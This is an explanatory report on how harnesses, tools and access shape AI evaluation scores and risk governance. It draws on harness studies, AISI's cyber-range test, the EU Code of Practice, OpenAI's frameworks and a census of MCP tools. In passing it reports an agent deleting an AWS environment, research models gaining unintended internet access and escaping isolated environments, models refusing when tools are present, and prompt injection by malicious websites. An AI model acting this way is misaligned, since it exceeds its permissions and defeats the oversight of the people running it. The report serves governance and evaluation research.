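Planner-actor-rater and plan-first had identical tools, so comparing them better isolates the effect of the loop's structure. Opus's scores differed by about 1 point and Sonnet's by about 3. Haiku scored 26 points lower with plan-first, and Gemini scored 11 points higher. The loop's structure alone can clearly affect the score, but for some models it barely does.

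Starace correctly predicted that at least one model would show a gap of at least 10 points on the easier questions. A prediction that planner-actor-rater would beat ReAct only on the harder questions mostly held for Anthropic's models but failed for the other two.

Starace expected a plan written in advance to help most on tasks with attached files. This happened in only one of ten comparisons, and the effect disappeared when Starace excluded the faulty runs. Only 16 questions had attached files, so the results are weak evidence for or against the prediction.

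Starace also expected more capable models to depend less on the harness. Anthropic's models followed this pattern on the easier questions, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but on the harder questions Opus had the largest gap of any model. Starace concludes that better models won't necessarily make the problem go away.

The tools may partly explain that conclusion. Between the two harnesses with identical tools, the gaps on the harder questions are 26, 3 and 1 points, which is the order Starace predicted. Perhaps the stronger models' scores depended mostly on which tools they had, while the loop also lowered Haiku's score. Three models from one company are too few to settle this, but running ReAct again with the other harnesses' tools would be an easy test.

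Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money, contrary to the original plan. A harness that requires a model to plan may help less when the model already reasons at length before it acts, so the gaps could be smaller in current products.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard has results for many more combinations. It tests models on benchmarks in areas such as software engineering, web browsing and scientific work, and reports both accuracy and cost. It typically uses two harnesses per benchmark, one built for that benchmark and a general-purpose one in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. Zhu and colleagues cite it as evidence that the same model can get substantially different scores on the same benchmark.

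Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used the leaderboard's data on 18 models to ask whether the model or the harness matters more. They predicted each score from the benchmark and the money spent, which accounted for about half the variation. Adding the identity of the harness improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model.

In the strongest cases, a specialized harness matched the accuracy of the general one at about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that AI progress usually cuts the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, so changing the harness could reduce costs as much as roughly two years of progress.

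Their main caveat is that these effects are all measured relative to the leaderboard's general-purpose harness. If that baseline had not allowed tool calls, many of the alternatives would have looked far better. The specialized harnesses may also be of little use outside their own benchmark.

The finding that harnesses explain more of the variation in scores than models do also depends on which harnesses and models the leaderboard included. Adding a few very weak models would increase the share attributed to models, and adding a few badly built harnesses would increase the share attributed to harnesses. The finding is good evidence that harnesses matter a lot, but it doesn't support any general ratio between the two.

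Studies disagree about whether changing the harness changes how models rank. Gundlach and colleagues found substantial reordering on most benchmarks, though not on SciCode. Ndzomga, cited by Starace, covered 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations and found that scores changed but the ranking stayed stable. Both findings could be true if strong models reliably beat weak ones and models of similar strength often switch ranks. Starace also cites a large study by Gringras in which harnesses had only small effects on measured safety when the question format stayed the same, so a large effect on one kind of test may not carry over to another.

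### Knowing biology and running code

When the subject is dangerous, it matters why a model scored low. If a model fails a biology task that requires it to write and run a program, it may lack the biology knowledge, or it may have that knowledge but struggle with the code. Someone could fix the coding problem in an afternoon by giving the model a better harness.

*Same Biology, Different Scores* introduces DISSECT, a set of nine biosecurity tasks designed to tell these apart. It includes two matched pairs, one in molecular biology and one in reasoning about biosecurity. Each pair tests the same scientific content once with code and once without.

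Some models scored close to the maximum without code and close to zero when they had to run code. The ranking of the models could also change. An evaluator who used only the version with code could conclude that a model knew little biology when it knew a great deal.

Tools sometimes lowered scores in other ways. Access to code could distract models on tasks that mainly required reasoning. Some models also refused questions when a tool interface was present but answered them without one. A refusal is a safeguard that a user may get around, so a test that counts it as a wrong answer will understate what the model can do.

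Two matched pairs are enough to show that such reversals happen, but not how often, and the paper calls its findings preliminary. So far, the method is more valuable than the numbers, because it holds the scientific content fixed and changes only what the model has to do with it.

### One model on both sides of a threshold

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of very difficult academic questions. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scores 41.4% on it, and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 57.2%. *Stop Reporting System-Level AI Reasoning as Individual Model Capability* describes Pro as the same model with tools and parallel computation, which means it works on a question along several lines at once. The paper objects to leaderboards listing both scores as "GPT-5.5".

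Suppose a regulator required extra safeguards for any model scoring 50% or more on the exam. (No regulator uses this rule, and the exam doesn't measure danger.) GPT-5.5 would fall below the threshold at 41.4%, while GPT-5.5 Pro would exceed it at 57.2%. If Pro is the same model with the same weights, a company could determine whether the rule applied by choosing which configuration to submit.

It is tempting to credit the 15.8-point difference to tools, but the two scores differ in parallel computation as well. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) supplies the two missing combinations:

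| | Without tools | With tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 43.1% | 57.2% |

Tools add 10.8 points to the ordinary version's score and 14.1 to Pro's. Parallel computation adds 1.7 points without tools and 5.0 with them. Together, tools and parallel computation add 15.8 points to the ordinary version's score, but their separate gains sum to only 12.5. The other 3.3 points appear only when the model has both, so they can't be attributed to either one alone.

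Tools seem to account for most of the difference. GPT-5.5 would pass the 50% threshold with tools alone, but not with parallel computation alone. If the threshold were 55%, it would need both.

Even the 10.8-point gain doesn't isolate the effect of the tools. OpenAI doesn't say which tools the models had, so the gain could come from a calculator, web search or something else. Models with tools may also use more tokens, which could explain some of the gain. If the tools included web search, a model might occasionally have found a published answer instead of working it out.

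A controlled comparison would add one tool at a time and keep the model weights, instructions, questions, number of parallel attempts and token limit the same. Testers would block pages that contain the answers and repeat each run to see how much the score varies by chance. Repeating the comparison at several token limits would show whether the tool still helps when the model without it can think for longer.

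All six models in OpenAI's table, which come from three companies, score below 50% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and above 50% with them. Tools also change the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro falls from second place to last when the models get tools. With tools, the older GPT-5.4 Pro beats GPT-5.5 Pro by 58.7% to 57.2%, but it trails slightly without them. A threshold of "50% on Humanity's Last Exam" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the tools and the budget.

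### The Zero Energy test

Tests of dangerous capabilities also depend on the conditions, and their results matter more. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described the institute's hardest hacking test to date. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model tries to break into. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in an earlier range, but not in this one.

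Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run.

The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, so its true success rate on this network is probably well above half, but the result doesn't prove that it always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding all twelve times.

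The models began on a computer running Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for security testing, as Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports. They had a goal and no further instructions. The other main conditions push the result in different directions:

| Condition | In the test | Compared with a real attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards | Disabled | Harder for public users, who would face refusals and monitoring |
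| Defenders | Automated protection, with nobody watching or responding | Harder against an alert security team |
| Starting access | No login, but more access to internal systems than AISI intended | Harder for an attacker with no foothold |
| Internet | None | Easier with access to outside information and tools |
| Human help | None | Easier with an expert to guide the agent |
| Network | Small, with no cloud services or real users | Could be easier or harder |

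AISI also had to turn off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onward.

The extra starting access was a mistake in the setup. AISI says it effectively put the models in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold inside the network. The result is therefore stronger evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one. The next version of the range will test the two separately.

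The results also depended on the budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A 24-hour limit would have turned at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes into failures. GPT-6.2 Astra's median token use was about 29 times the limit used for AISI's February estimate.

The result most strongly supports a claim about the model without its safeguards. Given a machine set up for security testing and a few hundred dollars, GPT-6.2 Astra could get through a small but carefully defended network on its own. Anyone who argues that the public can't use it for this now has to rely on OpenAI's safeguards or the victim's defenses, rather than on the model's lack of ability.

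AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that its results do not reflect performance in public use, where safeguards are engaged. The test also can't show whether the model could avoid a security team, keep its access for long or do damage on a live network. AISI did not measure how much the model would help a human attacker.

The test is quite relevant to OpenAI's own risk rating. OpenAI classed both GPT-6.2 models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level, and AISI says its results support that rating. One criterion for the level is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. That criterion concerns ability, so testing without safeguards was the right choice, whereas a test of the public product would need to leave them on.

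GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret. AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. One success shows that a model can do something under the test conditions, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't find the right conditions. AISI calls the Astra results "a floor, not a ceiling", and Zorz reports that a better harness could improve results.

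### Standard harness or strongest harness

Some evaluators want to use the same harness for every model, while others want to use the best one they can find or build for each.

Zhu and colleagues argue for a standard harness because, when two models are scored in different harnesses, nobody can tell how much of the difference in scores comes from the models. They compare it to a wind tunnel, which holds the air's speed, density and temperature constant so that engineers can compare two wings. They would standardize only the comparison of models and leave companies free to build their products however they like.

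The analogy is good, but it also shows a weakness of using a standard harness. A wing designed for high speed may do badly in a slow wind tunnel, and a standard harness may likewise suit some models better than others, as Starace's results suggest. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic could train Claude to work especially well in Claude Code, its own harness, and a neutral harness would then remove part of the benefit of that training. A ranking from one standard harness is fair in that all models face the same conditions, but a different standard harness might produce a different ranking. Running the comparison in two or three harnesses would at least show whether that happens.

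The argument for testing models with the strongest harness is that attackers have no reason to use a standard one. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reports that only one model finished Booz Allen's test until a cheap harness let the others catch up. An evaluator who had stopped before adding that harness would have underestimated most of the models.

In the notation used earlier, the two sides want different quantities, and there is no reason to expect these quantities to agree. A fair comparison of two models is S(M₁, H, T, B) − S(M₂, H, T, B), with the same harness, tools and budget in both terms. A worst-case estimate is the largest value of S(M, H, T, B) for one model across all the harnesses, tools and budgets that an attacker could plausibly get.

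In Starace's data, the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus depends on the harness. With ReAct as the standard harness, GPT-5.5 beats Opus by more than 20 points on the harder questions. When each model uses its best harness of the three, Opus scores 83.7% and GPT-5.5 scores 82.2%. GPT-5.5 is therefore probably the better choice for a company that has already built its product on ReAct, but the two models are about equal for assessing what a criminal could do with either.

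Scores from each model's strongest harness are a poor basis for ranking models because the effort spent tuning the harnesses is rarely equal. Starace notes that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two models in one study and did less for the rest. A company could easily make its own model look better by working hardest on that model's harness. Taking the best of several noisy scores also slightly overstates a model's capability, since the highest score may be partly due to luck.

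Unequal elicitation effort matters less for a safety decision when the model passes the danger threshold. AISI didn't need a better harness to learn that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into Zero Energy. Extra elicitation is most useful when a model falls just short of the threshold, because it could pass with a better harness. It is more reassuring when a model fails badly in several good harnesses, although DISSECT's drop from near-perfect scores to near zero is a reason to check that a simple obstacle isn't the cause.

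No evaluator can try every harness, so a model's true maximum performance remains unknown. A new harness can also raise that maximum after the test, without any change to the model. A worst-case estimate made before Cairn, the harness used in the 2026 spree, would need to be rechecked once anyone could download Cairn.

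## Access to tools as a source of risk in its own right

A harness like Cairn makes existing models more useful to criminals, but a risk assessment that looks only at a model's abilities misses this added risk. The assessment needs a separate term for what a model's environment allows it to do.

### Capability, propensity and affordance

A model's affordances are what its situation allows it to do, which depends on the tools, accounts and networks it can reach. Its capabilities are what it could do with suitable tools, whether or not it has them. Its propensities are what it tends to do when it has a choice.

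Suppose a shop's owner asks an agent to free space on the shop's server. The ability to write the command that would erase the order database is a capability. Access to a shell on the server, under an account with permission to erase the database, is an affordance. A habit of deleting large files without checking their contents is a propensity. Accidentally erasing the database this way requires all three. With a read-only account, even a skilled and reckless agent would leave the orders intact.

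A malicious user can ask the agent to erase a database, even if the agent has no bad habits of its own. Whether the database is erased then depends on the account's permissions and on whether the model refuses.

These terms also help distinguish the explanations given for the AWS outage of December 2025. Nobody doubted that the agent, Kiro, had the capability to delete the environment. Amazon blamed the engineer's permissions, which are an affordance, while the Financial Times's sources stressed Kiro's choice to delete the environment, which is closer to a propensity.

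A model's capabilities and affordances overlap. A skilled agent with a shell may be able to install a missing program or find a forgotten password, and so gain affordances that nobody meant to give it. Tools also raise test scores, as they did for GPT-5.5 on Humanity's Last Exam. Evaluators therefore need to find out both what the model could do with good tools and which tools it will actually have.

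### The EU's list of risk sources

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* makes this distinction explicitly. The chapter is part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, and describes one way for makers of the most advanced models to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The experts who led the drafting assumed the Act's duties for such models would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

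The chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Connecting a smaller model to a hospital's servers doesn't trigger this presumption, however much harm the model could do there.

For the models it does cover, an appendix lists possible sources of risk. The 14 capabilities include offensive hacking, long-term planning and skill at using tools, including operating a computer. The ten propensities include "lawlessness" and a tendency to make things up. Access to tools is in a separate list, headed "Model affordances and other systemic risk sources", whose first entry also covers access to computing power and to physical systems such as critical infrastructure.

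A company could therefore worry about its model's access to a shell separately from the model's skill at using one. The list of affordances is broad, though, and includes the level of human oversight, the number of users and the vulnerability of whatever the model might affect. Some of these are not affordances in the usual sense, which may be why the heading adds "other" sources.

The chapter applies to models and not to "AI systems", the Act's term for products built on them, and a tool is usually part of the product. Even so, a recital (an introductory statement that guides interpretation) says that assessments should include other software into which the model may be integrated, as far as this is reasonably foreseeable. They should also consider the system's architecture and the computing power available when the model runs. The European Commission text says these can all change a model's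 effects, for example by making its safeguards less effective. A filter designed for chat replies might miss a harmful command inside a tool call.

The word "foreseeable" matters here. Any company that sells a coding model can foresee that customers will give the model a shell, but it can't be expected to foresee every program that one hospital's IT department will connect.

### Which version counts as the model

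The glossary states that one model may have many versions, including "versions with access to different tools". In risk assessment, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk. These include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use.

Under this definition, a company would also have to assess GPT-5.5 Pro if that version adds to the risk. This would close most of the gap in the imaginary exam rule from the discussion of test scores, which let a company submit GPT-5.5 and leave out the higher-scoring Pro version.

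The definition works less well for versions that customers make. If a customer writes an MCP server and connects it to a model, the model has access to a different tool and so looks like a new version. The company that trained the model may never learn that this version exists.

### Testing with the tools people will use

Companies that sign the Code agree to test their models with at least state-of-the-art elicitation. They can adjust the computing time, the scaffolding and the tools, among other things. There are two minimum requirements:

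- The company has to match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario it is studying.
- It has to match the way it expects people to use the model, for example by providing equivalent scaffolding or tools. This covers products that it is planning or considering. It also covers products that already use similar models, if the company knows about them and can't rule out the same use of its own model.

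Neither requirement specifies a standard harness. The misuse requirement is close to the view that evaluators should use the strongest harness an attacker could get. Since the 2026 spree, matching a lone criminal presumably means testing with something at least as good as Cairn. To match the expected use of a coding model, evaluators would need to give it a shell and probably a browser.

The European Commission chapter also recommends allowing enough time and staff to do this properly. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations and mentions engineering support to fix software bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. A tester with that support should notice when a model fails because of a misplaced comma in a tool call.

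The rules for setting thresholds are weaker. For the most serious types of risk, including cyberattacks, a company has to define risk tiers "in terms of model capabilities". It may add propensities, risk estimates or other suitable measures, but the chapter doesn't require it to include affordances, such as access to tools. Two products built on the same model could therefore be in the same tier even if one only answers questions in a chat window and the other operates the pumps at a waterworks, where it could do far more damage. The company would still have to consider access to the pumps when it decided whether the overall risk was acceptable.

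### When a new tool reopens the assessment

Before releasing a model, a signatory gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable. The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. One example is a material change in the model's affordances through "access to additional tools". Other examples are new product integrations and serious incidents.

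The deadline depends on who made the change. If the company changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must complete a full assessment before releasing the change. Otherwise, it has "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. Companies must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions, including one for models whose capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed.

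A model company that launches a feature letting its agent use customers' signed-in browsers would need to consider before the launch whether its old argument still holds. If Google adds a similar feature to Chrome, as it did with auto-connect, other companies' models gain much the same access, but those companies only have to respond within a reasonable time. This difference is hard to avoid, because a company can't assess in advance a tool that someone else releases without warning. But it means a period of greater risk can begin before anyone has examined the risk.

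"Materially" leaves room for judgment too. Giving unrestricted shell access to a model that previously had no tools would surely justify a new assessment and adding a weather tool wouldn't, but many changes fall in between. A product could also gain fifty small tools over a year, none of them material individually, and end up with access that nobody would have approved all at once. The six-month update should catch some of this if the company reviews the total and not just the latest addition.

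### The "similarly safe" exemption

A new model has fewer obligations if it qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed. Its maker can skip the independent external evaluation, for example, and doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report. The European Commission chapter sets three tests for this:

1. The company doesn't foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
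2. The new model scores no higher than the old one on lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
3. The company knows of no difference in "capabilities, propensities, and safety mitigations" that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk has increased.

Test 3 leaves out affordances, although the chapter includes them in several similar lists. A company could release last year's model again with only one change, access to customers' email accounts. The weights would be the same, so the benchmark scores should be too if the testers don't use the new access. The model's capabilities, propensities and safeguards would also be the same.

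The company still shouldn't get the exemption. An agent that can send email creates new ways to cause harm, so the model would probably fail test 1. The phrase about other reasonable grounds in test 3 would also apply. Omitting the word "affordances" is therefore less serious than it first appears, but it could mislead a company that treats the three named items as a checklist. Adding the word would be an easy fix.

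### OpenAI's risk tiers

OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May. The framework explains how the company meets its obligations under the EU Code and a similar California law. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and loss of control. It has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation, and the company calls its approach there exploratory.

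In cybersecurity, a Tier 1 model offers roughly what people can already find publicly, or some material help with known methods of attack. A Tier 2 model gives small organizations a substantial boost, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model is either a "tool-augmented model" that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or a model that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

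The top tier for biological weapons also mentions tools. A model reaches it if, when connected to tools and equipment, it could complete the whole process of making a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. The tiers for loss of control mention autonomy and deception but not tools, and OpenAI describes most of them as exploratory.

These definitions treat tools as part of a capability. They classify a model by whether it could do the dangerous thing if it had the tools, even if no customer has connected them. This is sensible for misuse, since an attacker will connect whatever helps, but less useful for accidents. A modest Tier 1 model could delete a power company's records if the company gave it an administrator's account, but having that account would not change its tier.

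The phrase "tool-augmented" is also vague. A calculator and a full set of security testing programs are both tools, and the definition doesn't specify which tools or how much computing power evaluators should provide, so two competent teams could reach different conclusions about the same model.

OpenAI partly compensates for this by treating any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because later scaffolding may bring out more. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. Both policies are good, but a lower bound doesn't show how much more a model might be able to do, so the company still has to choose a safety margin by judgment.

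OpenAI considers system-level measures, such as monitoring after release, better suited to the risk of harmful manipulation than testing the model beforehand. Election interference, for instance, depends on accounts, audiences and coordination that a laboratory can't easily reproduce. Agents with unusual access could pose a similar problem, since the harm depends on what a particular customer has connected.

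OpenAI's approach is still based on its older *Preparedness Framework*, which has two main thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing a new version of the framework, after an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during internal testing.

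OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, announced the first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. It explained that the rating describes what Astra can do "with the right tools and access". Someone who hears only that a model is "Critical" will miss that condition. A member of the public using Astra in an ordinary chat window has neither the tools nor the access, and would also face refusals.

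### Access before release

A model can have dangerous access long before it is released to customers. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behavior. Ideally, these documents would become safety cases, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

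OpenAI's fullest recent account of its practices is *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release.

During research, OpenAI's models train in isolated computing environments without live internet access. Employees can later use the same model with the internet and the company's own systems, but OpenAI first tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect its unsafe actions. In effect, a large increase in access triggers a review even if the weights haven't changed. This is the closest OpenAI comes in these documents to treating access as a risk in itself.

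The policy follows two incidents. EconoTimes reports that the July incident involving Hugging Face showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. The researchers had not meant to give it that access, so a list of approved tools would have understated what it could do. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and it now has teams of models try to break out of its environments.

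Reviewing a model at each stage won't necessarily catch smaller changes within a stage. If OpenAI added a new tool to a product that was already public, the model wouldn't move to a new stage, so only another rule, such as the EU's, could require a new assessment.

| Document | How tools come in | What leads to a new assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European Commission chapter | Skill with tools is a capability, and access to them is a separate source of risk | A material change, including access to more tools, and a regular six-month update for the most capable models |
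| OpenAI's governance framework, May 2026 | The top cyber and biological tiers describe models with tools | Assessment can continue after release, using monitoring and incident reports |
| OpenAI's account of its practices, November 2026 | The company monitors all internal uses that involve tools | A move from research to staff use, or from staff use to release |

### Counting the tools

A company that has to track its models' affordances needs to know which tools people connect to them. The EU chapter suggests watching software repositories and public forums for patterns of use. Stein, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, did this on a large scale for *How are AI agents used?* (2026), collecting 177,436 tools from public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026.

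Most of the servers came from GitHub, where Stein searched for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, a user's mark of interest. Others came from Smithery, a directory of MCP servers. The search produced 73,338 possible servers. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped remove those that were documentation or unrelated code, and 19,388 remained after this and other filtering.

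The same model then classified each tool. Perception tools read data, for example by searching for concert tickets. Reasoning tools analyze information or help with planning. Action tools change something outside the agent, such as a file, a bank balance or a web page. To check the results, 14 people with advanced degrees each labeled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model on a tool's type 81% of the time. They agreed less often on how general a tool was (72%, from a smaller group), so small differences in the generality figures don't mean much.

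Stein estimated use from monthly download figures on NPM and PyPI, two large public collections of software packages. The figures covered 3,854 of the servers, about a fifth.

Stein calls the set of things an agent can do its "action space", which is close to what the EU chapter calls affordances. Five attributes of tools determine its size:

| Attribute | What it describes | Main finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
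| Direct impact | Whether a tool reads, analyzes or changes things | Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use |
| Generality | Whether a tool works in a narrow setting, such as one company's service, or an open one, such as the web | General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of use |
| Task domain | The kind of work, and how much depends on it | Software development and IT account for 67% of tools |
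| Geography | Where people download the tools | The United States accounts for about half |
| AI co-authorship | Whether a coding agent helped to write the tool | The share of new servers with signs of this rose from 6% to 62% in 13 months |

The growth in action tools is the most important result for risk. In late 2024, people mostly downloaded tools that helped an agent find or think about information. By February 2026, nearly two-thirds of use involved action tools, which let the agent change something. The early growth came from tools for particular programs, and the later growth came from tools for operating a browser or a whole computer. Among servers from registered companies, action tools' share rose even more, from 21% to 71%.

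Action tools also tend to be the least restricted. Stein found that 94% of downloads of general-purpose tools involved the ability to act, such as by clicking on things, while 95% of the perception tools people downloaded worked only in narrow settings, typically reading one source of data. It would be safer if general-purpose tools could only read and the tools that can act were limited to narrow settings.

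The total number of public tools also grew from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 thirteen months later. Monthly downloads rose from around 80,000 to 14 million over the same period.

### Stakes and authorship

Few of the tools are for obviously dangerous work. Stein estimated the stakes by matching each tool to an occupation and using a US government survey in which workers report how much their decisions affect other people and their employers. Most action tools belong to occupations in the middle of the scale, such as computer systems administration. Finance is the main exception. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 to 1,578 in just over a year, and Stein has been helping the UK's financial authorities monitor them. Medical tools are more limited, and may process an image but not prescribe a drug.

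The survey is a rough guide because it rates occupations, not individual tools. A systems administrator's average decision may well be of medium importance, but the job also includes actions as destructive as Kiro's deletion of an AWS environment, and an agent with an administrator's shell can take those as easily as routine ones. The middle category therefore probably contains some of the most dangerous tools in the dataset.

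AI co-authorship seems to be the weakest sign of risk among the five attributes. Stein worries that agents could expand what they can do by building tools faster than people can review them. So far, the figures mainly show that programmers who write MCP servers use coding agents, as programmers now do for most things. A person who asks Claude Code to write a calendar tool hasn't lost control of anything. Co-authorship would matter more if agents started making and installing tools that nobody had asked for.

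### What the counts leave out

A download shows that someone, or some automated process, installed a server, but not whether an agent ever used it. Someone who sets up a fresh virtual machine every morning may download the same server each time, while a colleague who installed it once and uses it all day is counted once. Stein acknowledges that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out rather than what companies use day to day.

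The percentages for tools also assume that each installation of a server counts as one use of every tool on it. If a developer installs a search server with one tool and a desktop-control server with nine action tools, but only ever searches, the method records ten uses, nine of them actions. Browser and desktop servers often have many small tools for clicking, typing and scrolling, so this could inflate the share of action tools. The growth from 27% to 65% is large enough that the trend is probably real, but the exact figures measure installations rather than what agents did.

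A few popular servers can also change the totals substantially. By July 2026, Google's browser server alone had about 2.5 million downloads a week, or more than 10 million a month. That equals most of the 14 million Stein counted for all the matched servers in February.

The 67% share for software development has a simpler bias, since the downloads come from GitHub, NPM and PyPI, which mainly serve programmers. Stein compared them with figures from Smithery, which count uses and include servers that people don't have to download. IT tools made up 80% of use on Smithery, compared with 90% of the downloads, so software still dominates, but less than the main dataset suggests.

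The data omits many tools that aren't on GitHub, such as banks' internal tools and the connectors that chatbot companies build into their own products. Stein therefore treats the results as a lower bound on what agents can do.

For developer tools, the biggest gap in the data is the shell. Codex and Claude Code have one built in, so an agent can run thousands of commands without using an MCP server or being counted. If programmers switched from Google's browser server to the command-line version of the same functions, the data could show a fall in browser tools even though agents used browsers as much as before. Even where the dataset includes a general-purpose tool, such as a browser tool that can order groceries or download malware, it can't show what people do with it.

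Stein suggests tracking "skills", the downloadable instruction files for agents, because they describe particular tasks and so show more about how people use general-purpose tools. Stein also accepts that the whole method will stop working if agents start building their own tools as needed.

Even so, the study is useful to evaluators, because the EU chapter requires them to match the tools that people are likely to use, and the study has the best public figures on what those tools are. An evaluator who tested a coding model in early 2026 with only a search tool would have struggled to defend that choice. The study is much less informative about how often tools cause harm, which Stein did not try to measure. Download figures would look the same whether an increase in action tools came with more accidents or with better permissions and fewer accidents.

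### A method for organizations that use agents

The company that trains a model can only guess which tools its customers will connect to it, but each customer can check. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) offers a method for doing so, the Agentic Risk & Capability (ARC) Framework. Khoo and Foo work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, and Lee is at the Singapore University of Technology and Design.

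An organization starts by describing its agent's components, design and capabilities. The components are the language model, its instructions, its tools and its memory. The design covers how several agents work together, what each may access and how people monitor them. The capabilities are what the system can do without human help, such as running code, making payments or publishing statements in the organization's name.

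The organization then considers how each of these could go wrong. The agent itself may fail, an outsider may manipulate it, or a tool may malfunction. Anything plausible goes into a risk register, a list in which every risk has a source, a type of failure and a resulting harm. Khoo and colleagues give these examples:

| Risk | Source | Type of failure | What it endangers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
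| The agent overwhelms a database with inefficient or repeated queries | File and data management | The agent fails | Applications and infrastructure |
| A malicious website exposes the agent to prompt injection | Internet and search access | An outsider manipulates the agent | Potentially everything |
| A badly made tool doesn't check whether a user may perform a privileged action | Tools | A tool malfunctions | Control over identities and access |

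In the database example, the agent only has to read, so a team that assumed read-only access was safe would have missed the risk. The faulty tool is a confused deputy in the narrow sense, since it lets users do things through the agent that they couldn't do themselves.

Each risk in the register comes with recommended technical controls that make the failure less likely or limit the damage. The most basic controls are compulsory. Khoo and colleagues expect considerable risk to remain even after an organization adopts several of them.

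The word "capability" has a different meaning here from the one in the EU chapter. A model that writes excellent database queries but has no connection to a database has the capability in the EU's terms and lacks the affordance. In Singapore's terms, the system lacks the capability until someone connects the database. A laboratory could therefore correctly report that its model has strong capabilities while a customer correctly reports that the product built on it has almost none. Following a 1991 definition by Gaver, Khoo and colleagues use "affordances" for the components and design that make actions possible, including even the language model.

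Khoo and colleagues organize the method around capabilities because there are too many tools to write rules for each one. Stein counted 177,000, and nobody could maintain a separate policy for every one of them. Several search tools do nearly the same job, so one rule for searching can cover them all. A single tool can also do several jobs. GitHub's MCP server, for example, can both read proposed code changes and make changes itself. Managers who aren't engineers can also understand "this agent can make payments" more easily than the name of a piece of software.

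The approach works best for agents with narrow tools. An agent that can only search the web and draft replies has few capabilities and needs few controls. A shell is harder to assess this way because an accurate assessment would include most of the capabilities the framework lists. The organization would then have to check the account's permissions to learn what the agent can do. The framework covers permissions under access controls, which are probably the best place to start for an agent with a shell.

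Khoo and colleagues suggest including only risks supported by academic research or industry cases in the register, so that it doesn't fill up with fanciful ones. This is practical for a busy team, but a new kind of access may have no documented failures for its first few months. A company that connected agents to its employees' signed-in browsers in the week that Google announced auto-connect would have found no cases to cite, though it could still have listed the accounts open in those browsers.

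## The case for assessing tools alongside models, premise by premise

A company that connects an agent to its employees' browsers can list the accounts open in them. People disagree about whether anyone should also reassess the model at that point. The argument that someone should has five premises:

1. Harm depends on what a whole system can do.
2. Tools change what a system can do by enough to matter.
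3. Tools and their default settings change after someone has assessed the model.
4. People can assess those changes at a reasonable cost.
5. The results would change somebody's decision.

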